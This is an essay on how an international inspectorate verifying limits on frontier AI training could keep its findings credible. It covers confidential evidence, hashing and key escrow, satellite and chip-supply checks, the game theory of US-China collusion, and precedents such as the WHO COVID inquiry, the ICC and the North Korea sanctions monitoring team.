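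Both draft AI agreements are closer to the IAEA's approach. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* covers checks on banned AI research, which could include interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work and auditors inside selected organisations. The results would go to the executive council in reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The article does not give the other parties a copy or set a publication date.

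Scher and colleagues pay particular attention to independent verification by the United States and China. American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code for each declared training run, so each government would learn a great deal about the other's companies. Other parties would learn only what those two governments chose to share.

There are strong reasons not to send all of this evidence to every member. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most dangerous to share, because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for its training and try to remove its safeguards. Training methods are also sensitive, because they are trade secrets and because others could learn a banned technique from a detailed report on it. If more than 100 governments received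 such material, at least one would probably leak it.

But a finding can be useful without any of these details. Suppose an inspectorate reports that 30,000 H100 chips ran for 60 days at an undeclared site. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that, so the site could have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is about 60 times the November draft's limit for a single run. Anyone can check this from the chip count and the dates, but they can't tell from it whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. The evidence that would show this is the most likely to contain secrets.

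An inspectorate could therefore send satellite images, trade records and figures for total power use to all members at once, as is done with seismic data. It would keep material from inside a data centre confidential, but would still release the finding based on it on a fixed date.

### Fingerprints, delays and shared keys

Members would then have to trust a finding without seeing the evidence, much as outsiders have to trust the American intelligence on Lop Nur. Several existing techniques would make such a finding easier to trust.

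The inspectorate could publish its finding with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the evidence. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If inspectors publish the hash before they leave the site, and someone later changes the recorded number of chips from 30,000 to 20,000, anyone who sees the altered file can prove that it is not the original.

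A fingerprint can reveal a file's contents if the file has few possible values. For example, if a file contained only a chip count between zero and 100,000, anyone could compute the fingerprint of every possible count in under a second and see which one matched. Inspectors can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint. They should also give each measurement its own fingerprint, so that the inspectorate can later reveal the chip count without revealing the training code.

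A fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed, not that the measurements were right or that the verdict follows from them. It is useless if the original file disappears or if nobody is allowed to open it.

Delayed release would eventually let outsiders see more of the evidence. The inspectorate could publish the fingerprint on the day inspectors collect the data, the finding on day 30 and most of the technical evidence after two years. Many trade secrets lose value in that time because AI methods change quickly. Weights and dangerous methods may not become safe to publish, so inspectors should examine weights on site without copying them, and banned methods should stay secret for as long as the ban lasts. Evidence released after two years would come too late to help in a crisis, but a head who knows that specialists will eventually read it has a reason not to soften the finding.

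If only the secretariat keeps the evidence, a government can press the head to get rid of it. With escrow, several states would each store an encrypted copy that none could open alone. Secret sharing, which the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides the key into parts so that a chosen number of them, in any combination, can rebuild it. If two holders are needed, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point is compatible with every possible height. A key that needs four holders uses a curve that takes four points to determine.

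If the United States, China and five middle powers each hold one part, the number of parts needed to open the evidence determines who can open it and who can block access.

| Parts needed | Middle powers that must help one power to open it | Middle powers that must refuse for both powers to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 4 | 1 |

Requiring four parts is a reasonable compromise. The middle powers could open the evidence without the United States or China, and the United States would need the help of three of them to see Chinese secrets without China's permission. But pressure would shift to the five middle powers, and a few of them might agree to open a file improperly in return for chips or trade. The treaty should therefore let the holders open a file only in stated cases, such as a disputed finding, and only for an independent laboratory that reports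 its conclusion to all members.

### Which methods allow this now

Software that can fingerprint any digital file and divide the key that unlocks it is already widely available. It is less certain that inspectors can collect evidence about AI that is both reliable and safe to publish.

| Evidence | What it can show | Can an inspectorate publish it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Yes, if the supplier's licence allows it |
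| Total power use | The rough scale of computing | Yes, as daily totals |
| Chip inspections | How many chips a site has | Yes for the count; serial numbers as fingerprints |
| Training code and logs | Whether a run used approved methods | Only the finding and a fingerprint |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the logs are genuine | Only the result; the method is still experimental |
| Tamper-resistant records made by the chips | Whether chips were training or serving customers | No, the technology still needs development |

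The inspectorate should publish power data as daily totals because per-second readings might reveal how a company trains its models. The chip count is probably the best data to publish automatically, since it is simple, other inspectors can repeat it, and it reveals little about methods.

Methods for showing what the chips were doing are much less developed. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms. In principle, a developer could also supply a mathematical proof that a run had followed the rules without revealing its code or data. So far researchers have produced such proofs only for models far smaller than frontier ones, because the calculations take so much computing power. For now, a public statement that a site was training a forbidden model would depend mainly on people who had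 been inside the building.

### When inspectors cannot collect the evidence

An inspectorate can publish only the data its inspectors obtain. The WHO published a full report on its inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, but the inquiry lacked much of the evidence it needed. In January and February 2021, a team of 17 international experts worked in Wuhan with 17 Chinese experts. The WHO had no right to enter laboratories or demand records, so it depended on China's consent. The team asked for individual records of 174 early cases and received mostly summaries.

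The joint report, published on 30 March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The international team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. On the day the report was published, the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said publicly that the team had had difficulty obtaining raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation. In July 2021, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories.

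A later WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not supplied hundreds of early virus sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about safety in the city's laboratories. The head had spoken openly and the reports were public, but the question remained unresolved because the inspected state controlled the evidence.

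Equal distribution can let researchers keep working on data that are no longer available from the original source. In early 2023 Chinese scientists placed genetic data from a Wuhan market in an international database. Foreign researchers downloaded the data before they became unavailable there, so they could continue their work. They found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the COVID-19 virus, in samples that had also tested positive for it. This did not prove that the animals were infected.

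Automatic publication could also make access harder to obtain. A government that knows its rivals will receive every measurement has more reason to keep inspectors out, or to let them see only summaries. The founders of an AI inspectorate would therefore have to agree on the list of measurements before the first visit. They might have to accept a shorter list than the inspectors would like, because a longer one would be less useful if either power refused to follow it.

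An inspectorate can always publish its own requests. Its publication schedule could include a register of every site, record and interview that inspectors asked for, with the date and the state's answer. For example, an entry might show that on 3 May inspectors requested two months of power logs and received a one-page summary. Each entry is a technical finding like any other, and inspectors can make it without anyone's permission.

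## Can any design withstand the United States and China acting together?

Most of the protections described so far depend on some member objecting. If only one of the United States and China wants to suppress a finding, the inspectorate can usually count on the other to resist. If both do, only the middle powers and smaller states are left to object.

### The argument for pessimism

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

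1. Inspectors can learn whether the two powers are keeping the agreement only by entering sites that those powers control.
2. The two governments can withdraw access, money and staff at the same time.
3. No other government can make them reverse this or replace what they have withdrawn.
4. Therefore no rule can keep the inspectorate working against the wishes of both.

Whether an inspectorate can keep working under pressure from both powers depends on what "keep working" means. It could mean that the body still exists, with an office and a budget; that its head stays in post and is free to speak; that the record of findings stays complete and reaches every member; or that the two powers comply with the agreement. The argument that no design can withstand both powers is strongest for compliance, because an inspectorate cannot force a nuclear-armed great power to do anything. It is weakest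 for the record, because a finding is hard to recall once a hundred governments have copies.

The premise about withdrawal is true but incomplete. The two powers would have to act together, and each would have to trust the other not to take advantage once the inspectors had gone.

### What outsiders can learn without permission

A large data centre is hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with its servers and cooling, draws roughly 140 megawatts, which requires a substation and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate a building's maximum power, and use that to estimate the most chips it could run.

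However, American companies sell many of the sharpest commercial images, and the US government can restrict access to them. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to images that these companies supplied through a government service. An inspectorate would also need European and Asian suppliers. Airbus, for example, sells images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres.

People are another source. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they propose banning. A secret frontier project would have to employ some of them, and any of them might reveal it, as Soviet defectors revealed work on biological weapons. They would face severe risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but not those who report to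 a foreign body. In China, giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can lead to life imprisonment. An inspectorate could offer lawyers and resettlement, but it would need a member willing to shelter someone both powers wanted back.

The chip supply chain may be the best outside source, because much of its paperwork is kept outside the United States and China. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and coating machines.

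These records allow a check that neither power can easily falsify. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose memory makers sold 16 million stacks for this chip in one year, enough for at most two million B200s. If all countries' registers together listed only 1.7 million, up to 300,000 would be missing. Defective parts and warehouse stock would account for some of the gap, and the American memory maker Micron might refuse to share its records. Still, 300,000 chips would be enough for several very large training runs, and the inspectorate could report the gap without entering a data centre.

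The same check would reveal much less about China, which makes some of its own AI chips and is trying to make its own memory. Leaking would probably also be easier for American employees than for Chinese ones. A record built only from outside evidence would therefore contain more about the United States, and Washington could call it biased even if every entry was accurate. The inspectorate should publish its findings with an estimate of what it could have missed in each country.

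None of this evidence shows what the chips were doing. Remote checks cannot yet replace physical access, partly because an owner could decline to install the necessary software, as Scher and colleagues point out. But the rules can be written so that this matters less. Their draft, for example, allows only very small groups of chips outside monitored facilities. If the two powers expelled the inspectors, every large data centre in both countries would become unmonitored and therefore break this rule, and anyone with a satellite image could see the breach.

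Outside evidence will also lose value if AI research continues. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips would need about 3,700 three years later. Those chips would draw around five megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. An inspectorate that lost access could therefore produce a useful record for a few years, but probably not for decades.

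### What the middle powers could replace or compel

Money would be the easiest thing to replace. If the inspectorate cost $200 million a year, as in the earlier example, the United States and China could withhold their 42%, or $84 million. Twenty other countries could cover that by paying $4.2 million each. The whole annual budget is less than ASML charges for one of its most advanced machines. Replacing staff would be harder but possible, since Britain, France and Canada have strong AI researchers, and Britain has a government institute that tests frontier models.

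Nobody could replace access to American and Chinese data centres, but the middle powers could inspect sites on their own territory, including those that American companies own or Chinese companies rent. The United Arab Emirates, whose foreign minister signed the Call for Control, has been building a very large data centre for OpenAI and other American companies. Inspecting such sites would stop the two powers from moving forbidden work abroad. Washington could respond by exporting chips only to countries that keep inspectors out.

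The middle powers could also try to compel the United States and China to readmit inspectors, most plausibly by restricting supplies to the chip industry. The Dutch government has shown that such restrictions are possible by never letting ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. But it adopted that policy under American pressure, so the policy is weak evidence that the Netherlands would refuse both countries. ASML also makes the light source, a vital part of these machines, in California, where the US government could stop its export.

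Taiwan would be in the worst position. It relies on American weapons and political support against a Chinese government that claims the island, so if the two powers agreed, it would have no protector. Japan and South Korea have more room to resist, but both host American troops and trade heavily with China.

These governments have not yet formed a bloc, either. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland released with the Call includes the Netherlands and Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Japan and South Korea, two of the four places with the most leverage over chips, could still join. Taiwan's leaders would have trouble signing a statement addressed to UN member states, because Taiwan is not one.

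The middle powers could instead put pressure on companies. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. His *Statement* (2026) calls on every country to shut its market to AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A large market such as the EU could add the condition that a company's home government admit inspectors. American companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington to admit them. But European firms would lose some of the best AI systems while their competitors kept them, and many European governments might give in before Washington did. The condition would also have little effect on Chinese developers that release their models for anyone to download.

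Others can therefore replace everything the two powers withdraw except access to sites inside their borders. It is doubtful that anyone could force them to restore that access, because several governments would have to act together against their two largest trading partners and accept considerable losses.

### When the two powers would collude

Joint pressure is most likely when both governments are secretly breaking the limit, although each would still like the other to obey it, or when neither wants the limit any more. The second case can be legitimate, because governments may change a rule they no longer consider useful. An inspectorate should let them do so openly, but it should stop them from leaving the rule in place and hiding their breaches, because other states would go on obeying a limit that the two countries it was written for no longer followed.

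Rivals have hidden each other's secrets before. Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years during the Korean War, and American officials knew this and tried to keep it secret, as Arbitter (2020) recounts in a *Book Review* of *Secret Wars* by the political scientist Austin Carson. Carson argues that both governments feared a larger war if the public found out. He calls this collusion, but according to Lawfare's review of the book, he mostly means silent cooperation without an explicit deal. An inspectorate would struggle to prove that kind of collusion because there would be no agreement to discover.

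Carson and Allison Carnegie developed a related theory in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) about a government that supports an agreement and learns that another state is breaking it. If the government can force that state to stop, it gains by publishing the violation, because others see the rule working. If it cannot, publication may lead other states to conclude that violations are common and have few consequences, or may make them feel threatened and start breaking the rule themselves. The government then has a reason to stay silent. Carnegie and Carson found this pattern in declassified American documents on nuclear weapons programmes.

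This is a serious objection to publishing everything, and it could persuade an honest head. If she announced that both the United States and China were running forbidden projects, a third country might start its own. But the theory assumes that the government keeping the secret knows more than everyone else. If several states can see the data centres from above, they would soon find out anyway, and the head's silence would give them a reason to distrust her later reports. Carnegie and Carson also warn that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in the whole regime.

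The United States and the Soviet Union colluded more actively against the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that widespread non-proliferation was possible only because the two superpowers jointly coerced some states, and that they could do this only because most other states complied voluntarily. Maddux (2017) summarises their account in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, saying that each superpower wanted to share the burden of enforcement and avoid being exploited by the other. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, doubts that proliferation itself was the main cause and gives more weight to the Soviet Union reaching nuclear parity and to Soviet fears about West Germany.

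This cooperation was often close. In 1977 the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States, at some risk to a spy. Western pressure then stopped the preparations, although South Africa later built six bombs. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, recounts the episode and adds that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion".

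These cases show that bitter rivals can cooperate for decades when they share an interest, but they mostly cooperated to restrain others. At an AI inspectorate, the United States and China could similarly agree to send inspectors everywhere except their own countries. That agreement might be more stable than a pact to hide violations, because neither power would gain much by exposing the other, and the inspectorate would still appear active.

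### Would each power keep the other's secret?

Suppose the United States and China each have a secret training run and evidence of the other's. Each can keep quiet or give its evidence to the inspectorate. The numbers below are invented and show how good each result is for the two governments, with the American score first.

| | China keeps quiet | China exposes the American run |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
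| The United States exposes the Chinese run | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both governments keep quiet, both runs continue. If only the Chinese run becomes public, China has to stop or face pressure from other states, while the United States continues its own and gains a lead. If both runs become public, both governments lose most of what they wanted.

Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by exposing the Chinese run (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for China. If they choose only once, at the same time and without a binding deal, both should expose each other and end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps the inspectorate because it gives each country a reason to expose the other.

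But governments usually face such choices more than once. Let *d* be the chance that the two will face the same choice again next year, and suppose that one betrayal ends the silence for good. A government that always keeps quiet can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that exposes its rival now gets 4 this year and 1 in each later year, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping quiet is at least as good when *d* is one-third or more, so two governments that expect to deal with each other for years could sustain their silence quite easily.

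Outside evidence makes this harder. Suppose there is an even chance each year that satellite images or leaks will reveal both runs. The expected score for keeping quiet then falls from 3 to 2, halfway between 3 and 1, and *d* has to be at least two-thirds. The images help even if they cannot prove a breach in every case, because they make each government less confident that it will gain by keeping quiet.

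The inspectorate could also reward the government that comes forward first. Competition authorities do this with price-fixing cartels, by giving immunity to the first company that confesses. The treaty might let the first government to disclose both its own run and its rival's avoid a penalty and keep its council vote. If this raised the score for exposing the rival from 4 to 6, the two governments would stay silent only if *d* were at least 60%, or 80% with the outside evidence as well. But a government could break the limit, finish its run and confess just in time, so the reward should not include keeping the forbidden model.

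| Situation | Chance of meeting again needed for silence to pay |
|---|---|
| No outside evidence, no reward | 33% |
| Reward for the first to come forward | 60% |
| Even chance that outsiders reveal both runs | 67% |
| Both | 80% |

The example would favour collusion if China could respond to an exposure within hours by publishing its own file on the American run. The United States would then end up with 1 instead of 4 and would have no reason to expose China first. Evidence that each side already holds about the other would deter both from publishing. The inspectorate could accept evidence confidentially to hide its source, but the accused government would usually guess, because the world has only a few capable intelligence services.

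The incentive to expose the other's training run also disappears if neither government wants the limit. The United States would then gain nothing from stopping a Chinese run and might lose its own freedom to train. If exposing the rival scored only 2, silence would be the better choice even in a game played once. This is roughly what happened in Korea in 1957, when neither side wanted the weapons limit to bind it. Rules about evidence would help little in this case, and the inspectorate would depend on the other members.

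*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, suggests that competition for markets between the United States and China may limit collusion and give countries such as India some leverage. This is plausible for secret runs, because each government would worry that the other's run was producing a better product. It is less convincing for looser limits, which companies in both countries might welcome.

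### A court founded over both powers' objections

The ICC is the clearest case of other states founding an international institution despite opposition from both the United States and China. In July 1998 a conference in Rome adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China both said they had voted against it. The court opened in July 2002, after 60 states had ratified the statute. That August the United States passed a law allowing the president to use "all means necessary" to free any American the court detained, and later persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court.

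The International Criminal Court usually needs a referral from the UN Security Council to try crimes that citizens of non-members commit outside its members' territory. The Council referred Darfur in 2005, when the United States and China abstained, and Libya in 2011, when both voted in favour. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria.

The court has done little about the two powers themselves. In December 2020 its prosecutor declined to open an investigation into the treatment of Uyghurs, mainly because Chinese officials had allegedly committed most of the crimes inside China, where the court had no jurisdiction. The alleged American crimes in Afghanistan were within its jurisdiction, but the prosecutor gave them lower priority. The court does not appear to have issued a public warrant for any American or Chinese citizen.

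An AI inspectorate founded in the same way would probably have a similar reach. It could inspect data centres on its members' territory, whoever owned them, but could report little about activity inside the United States and China. This gap is larger for an inspectorate than for a court because large-scale AI computing is concentrated in those two countries, whereas serious crimes happen in many.

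The ICC is an incomplete test of joint pressure because China has mostly not been involved, apart from the joint declaration in Shenzhen. It is also too early to know whether the court can withstand the wider American sanctions.

### The team that replaced a UN panel on North Korea

For about 15 years, a UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The panel closed in April.

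That October, 11 states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The states needed no permission, because the Security Council's sanctions were still in force and any government may publish what it knows about violations.

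*The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team on 16 September, shows how the team works. The team combined information from its member governments with public sources, told 35 countries in advance what it was going to publish about them, and included replies that contained substantial new information. Every country had to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but the team estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 still work in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. It also estimates that North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from workers abroad in 2025.

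The team was willing to publish unwelcome facts about two permanent members of the Security Council, one of which had just closed the previous panel. But its lack of access made its estimates imprecise, and the upper figure for China is three and a half times the lower one. A similarly wide estimate from an AI inspectorate, say 20,000 to 70,000 undeclared chips, would show that something was wrong but might not prove a breach of a particular limit.

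Governments have acted on the team's work. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that the team's 11 members and the EU issued a statement in late October citing the findings and welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and workers abroad. The effect on China has been small. The team says 10,000 to 20,000 workers went home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

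North Korea disputes the team's right to exist. It has called the team a US-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference, according to Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*. North Korea would say this in any case, but the charge is easier to make because all 11 member states are American allies or close partners. The members themselves would prefer a UN body. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, they urge the Security Council to restore the old panel with its former strength and structure.

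This precedent is limited mainly because the United States belongs to the team. American intelligence probably supplies much of the evidence, and American power protects the other members from retaliation. The case therefore shows that a record can survive when Russia closes an institution and China allows it. Nobody has yet tried to build such a team to report on the United States and China together.

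### What survived in three cases

The table compares the ICC and the North Korea team with the Korean armistice commission, whose two sides both undermined it in the 1950s.

| | ICC | Monitoring of North Korea | Korean armistice commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Survives, under sanctions | The UN panel closed, and 11 states founded a new team | Survives, but supervises one side only |
| Senior officials | Many are under sanctions | The panel's experts lost their posts | No single head |
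| Record | Warrants remain in force | Continues, with wide estimates | No finding on the end of the weapons limit |
| Compliance by the states concerned | The United States and China reject its authority over them | Workers still go to China and Russia | Both sides evaded the limit |

The inspectorate and its record of findings can evidently survive separately. If founders have to choose, they should protect the record, because a new inspectorate can start from it, and an inspectorate without findings is of little use.

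The treaty could prepare for this with a continuation clause. If the United States and China both left or both barred inspectors for more than, say, 90 days, the agreement would stay in force among the other members. The remaining members' shares of the budget would rise by a fixed formula, the head would serve out her term, and the two powers' council seats would be suspended until they returned. Copies of the evidence would already be in several countries under the escrow rules described earlier. The 11 states took about six months to replace the UN panel on North Korea. A clause agreed in advance could reduce such a gap to a few days.

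The clause may make it easier for the two powers to leave, since nobody could accuse them of destroying the inspectorate if the remaining members kept it going. Those members would also still be accepting limits that the two most capable states had escaped. They might reasonably want the right to suspend their own limits while keeping the monitoring.

### The case for a body run by the two powers

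Scher and colleagues would accept vulnerability to joint pressure to get an agreement that might be achievable. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody restrained other countries, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. But together, the two powers could bring in almost every other country by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if those offers failed.

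The nuclear precedent partly supports this, because the superpowers did more than any international organisation to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Current politics also favours it. President Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre, yet he agreed to talks with China the same week. A body the two presidents might accept may be more useful than a better one that both would refuse.

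A two-power body would also resist pressure from one side quite well, because each government would have its own evidence. If the two powers really want to stop each other from building something dangerous, they have a stronger motive to inspect carefully than any international official does.

But the two governments may not be ready to run a two-power body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has an institution that combines the expertise to test frontier models with the authority to act on the results. Their first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. In June 2026 US officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing office, to pause publication of its reports on AI models. If one government can so easily stop its own testers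 from publishing, the two could agree to do the same to both countries' testers, and a two-power body would have no others.

The Tribune sets out the critics' case that a private channel between Washington and Beijing may reduce the risk of misunderstanding but gives the other 191 UN members nothing they can check. The two powers could begin with their own security and end up writing rules for everyone else. The article therefore urges India and others to help define terms such as "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the two powers settle them alone.

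This objection is partly about fairness, which the two powers may be willing to ignore, but its stronger form is practical. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers could manage enforcement only because most states went along voluntarily. States with no vote and no evidence have less reason to go along, particularly if they suspect that the two powers are exempting themselves. The nuclear bargain may also be weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing competition between the great powers is eroding the cooperation on which the non-proliferation system rested. A body that depends entirely on relations between two governments could fail as soon as those relations break down.

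A compromise would leave most decisions with the two powers but give other states their own evidence. The governments of the main chip-producing places could bargain for this at the start instead of waiting for a possible council seat, because the two powers can't track chips reliably without records from the factories in those places. In return for the records, these governments could demand a copy of the complete chip register, an observer on each inspection and the right to publish a technical finding without the council's consent. They would have the most bargaining power before the treaty was signed and much less once the tracking system was running.

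Taiwan would need special treatment because China would not accept it as a state. The World Trade Organization solved a similar problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory in 2002, a few weeks after China joined. An AI inspectorate could use the same formula, though China might agree only if Taiwan supplied its records without receiving everyone else's.
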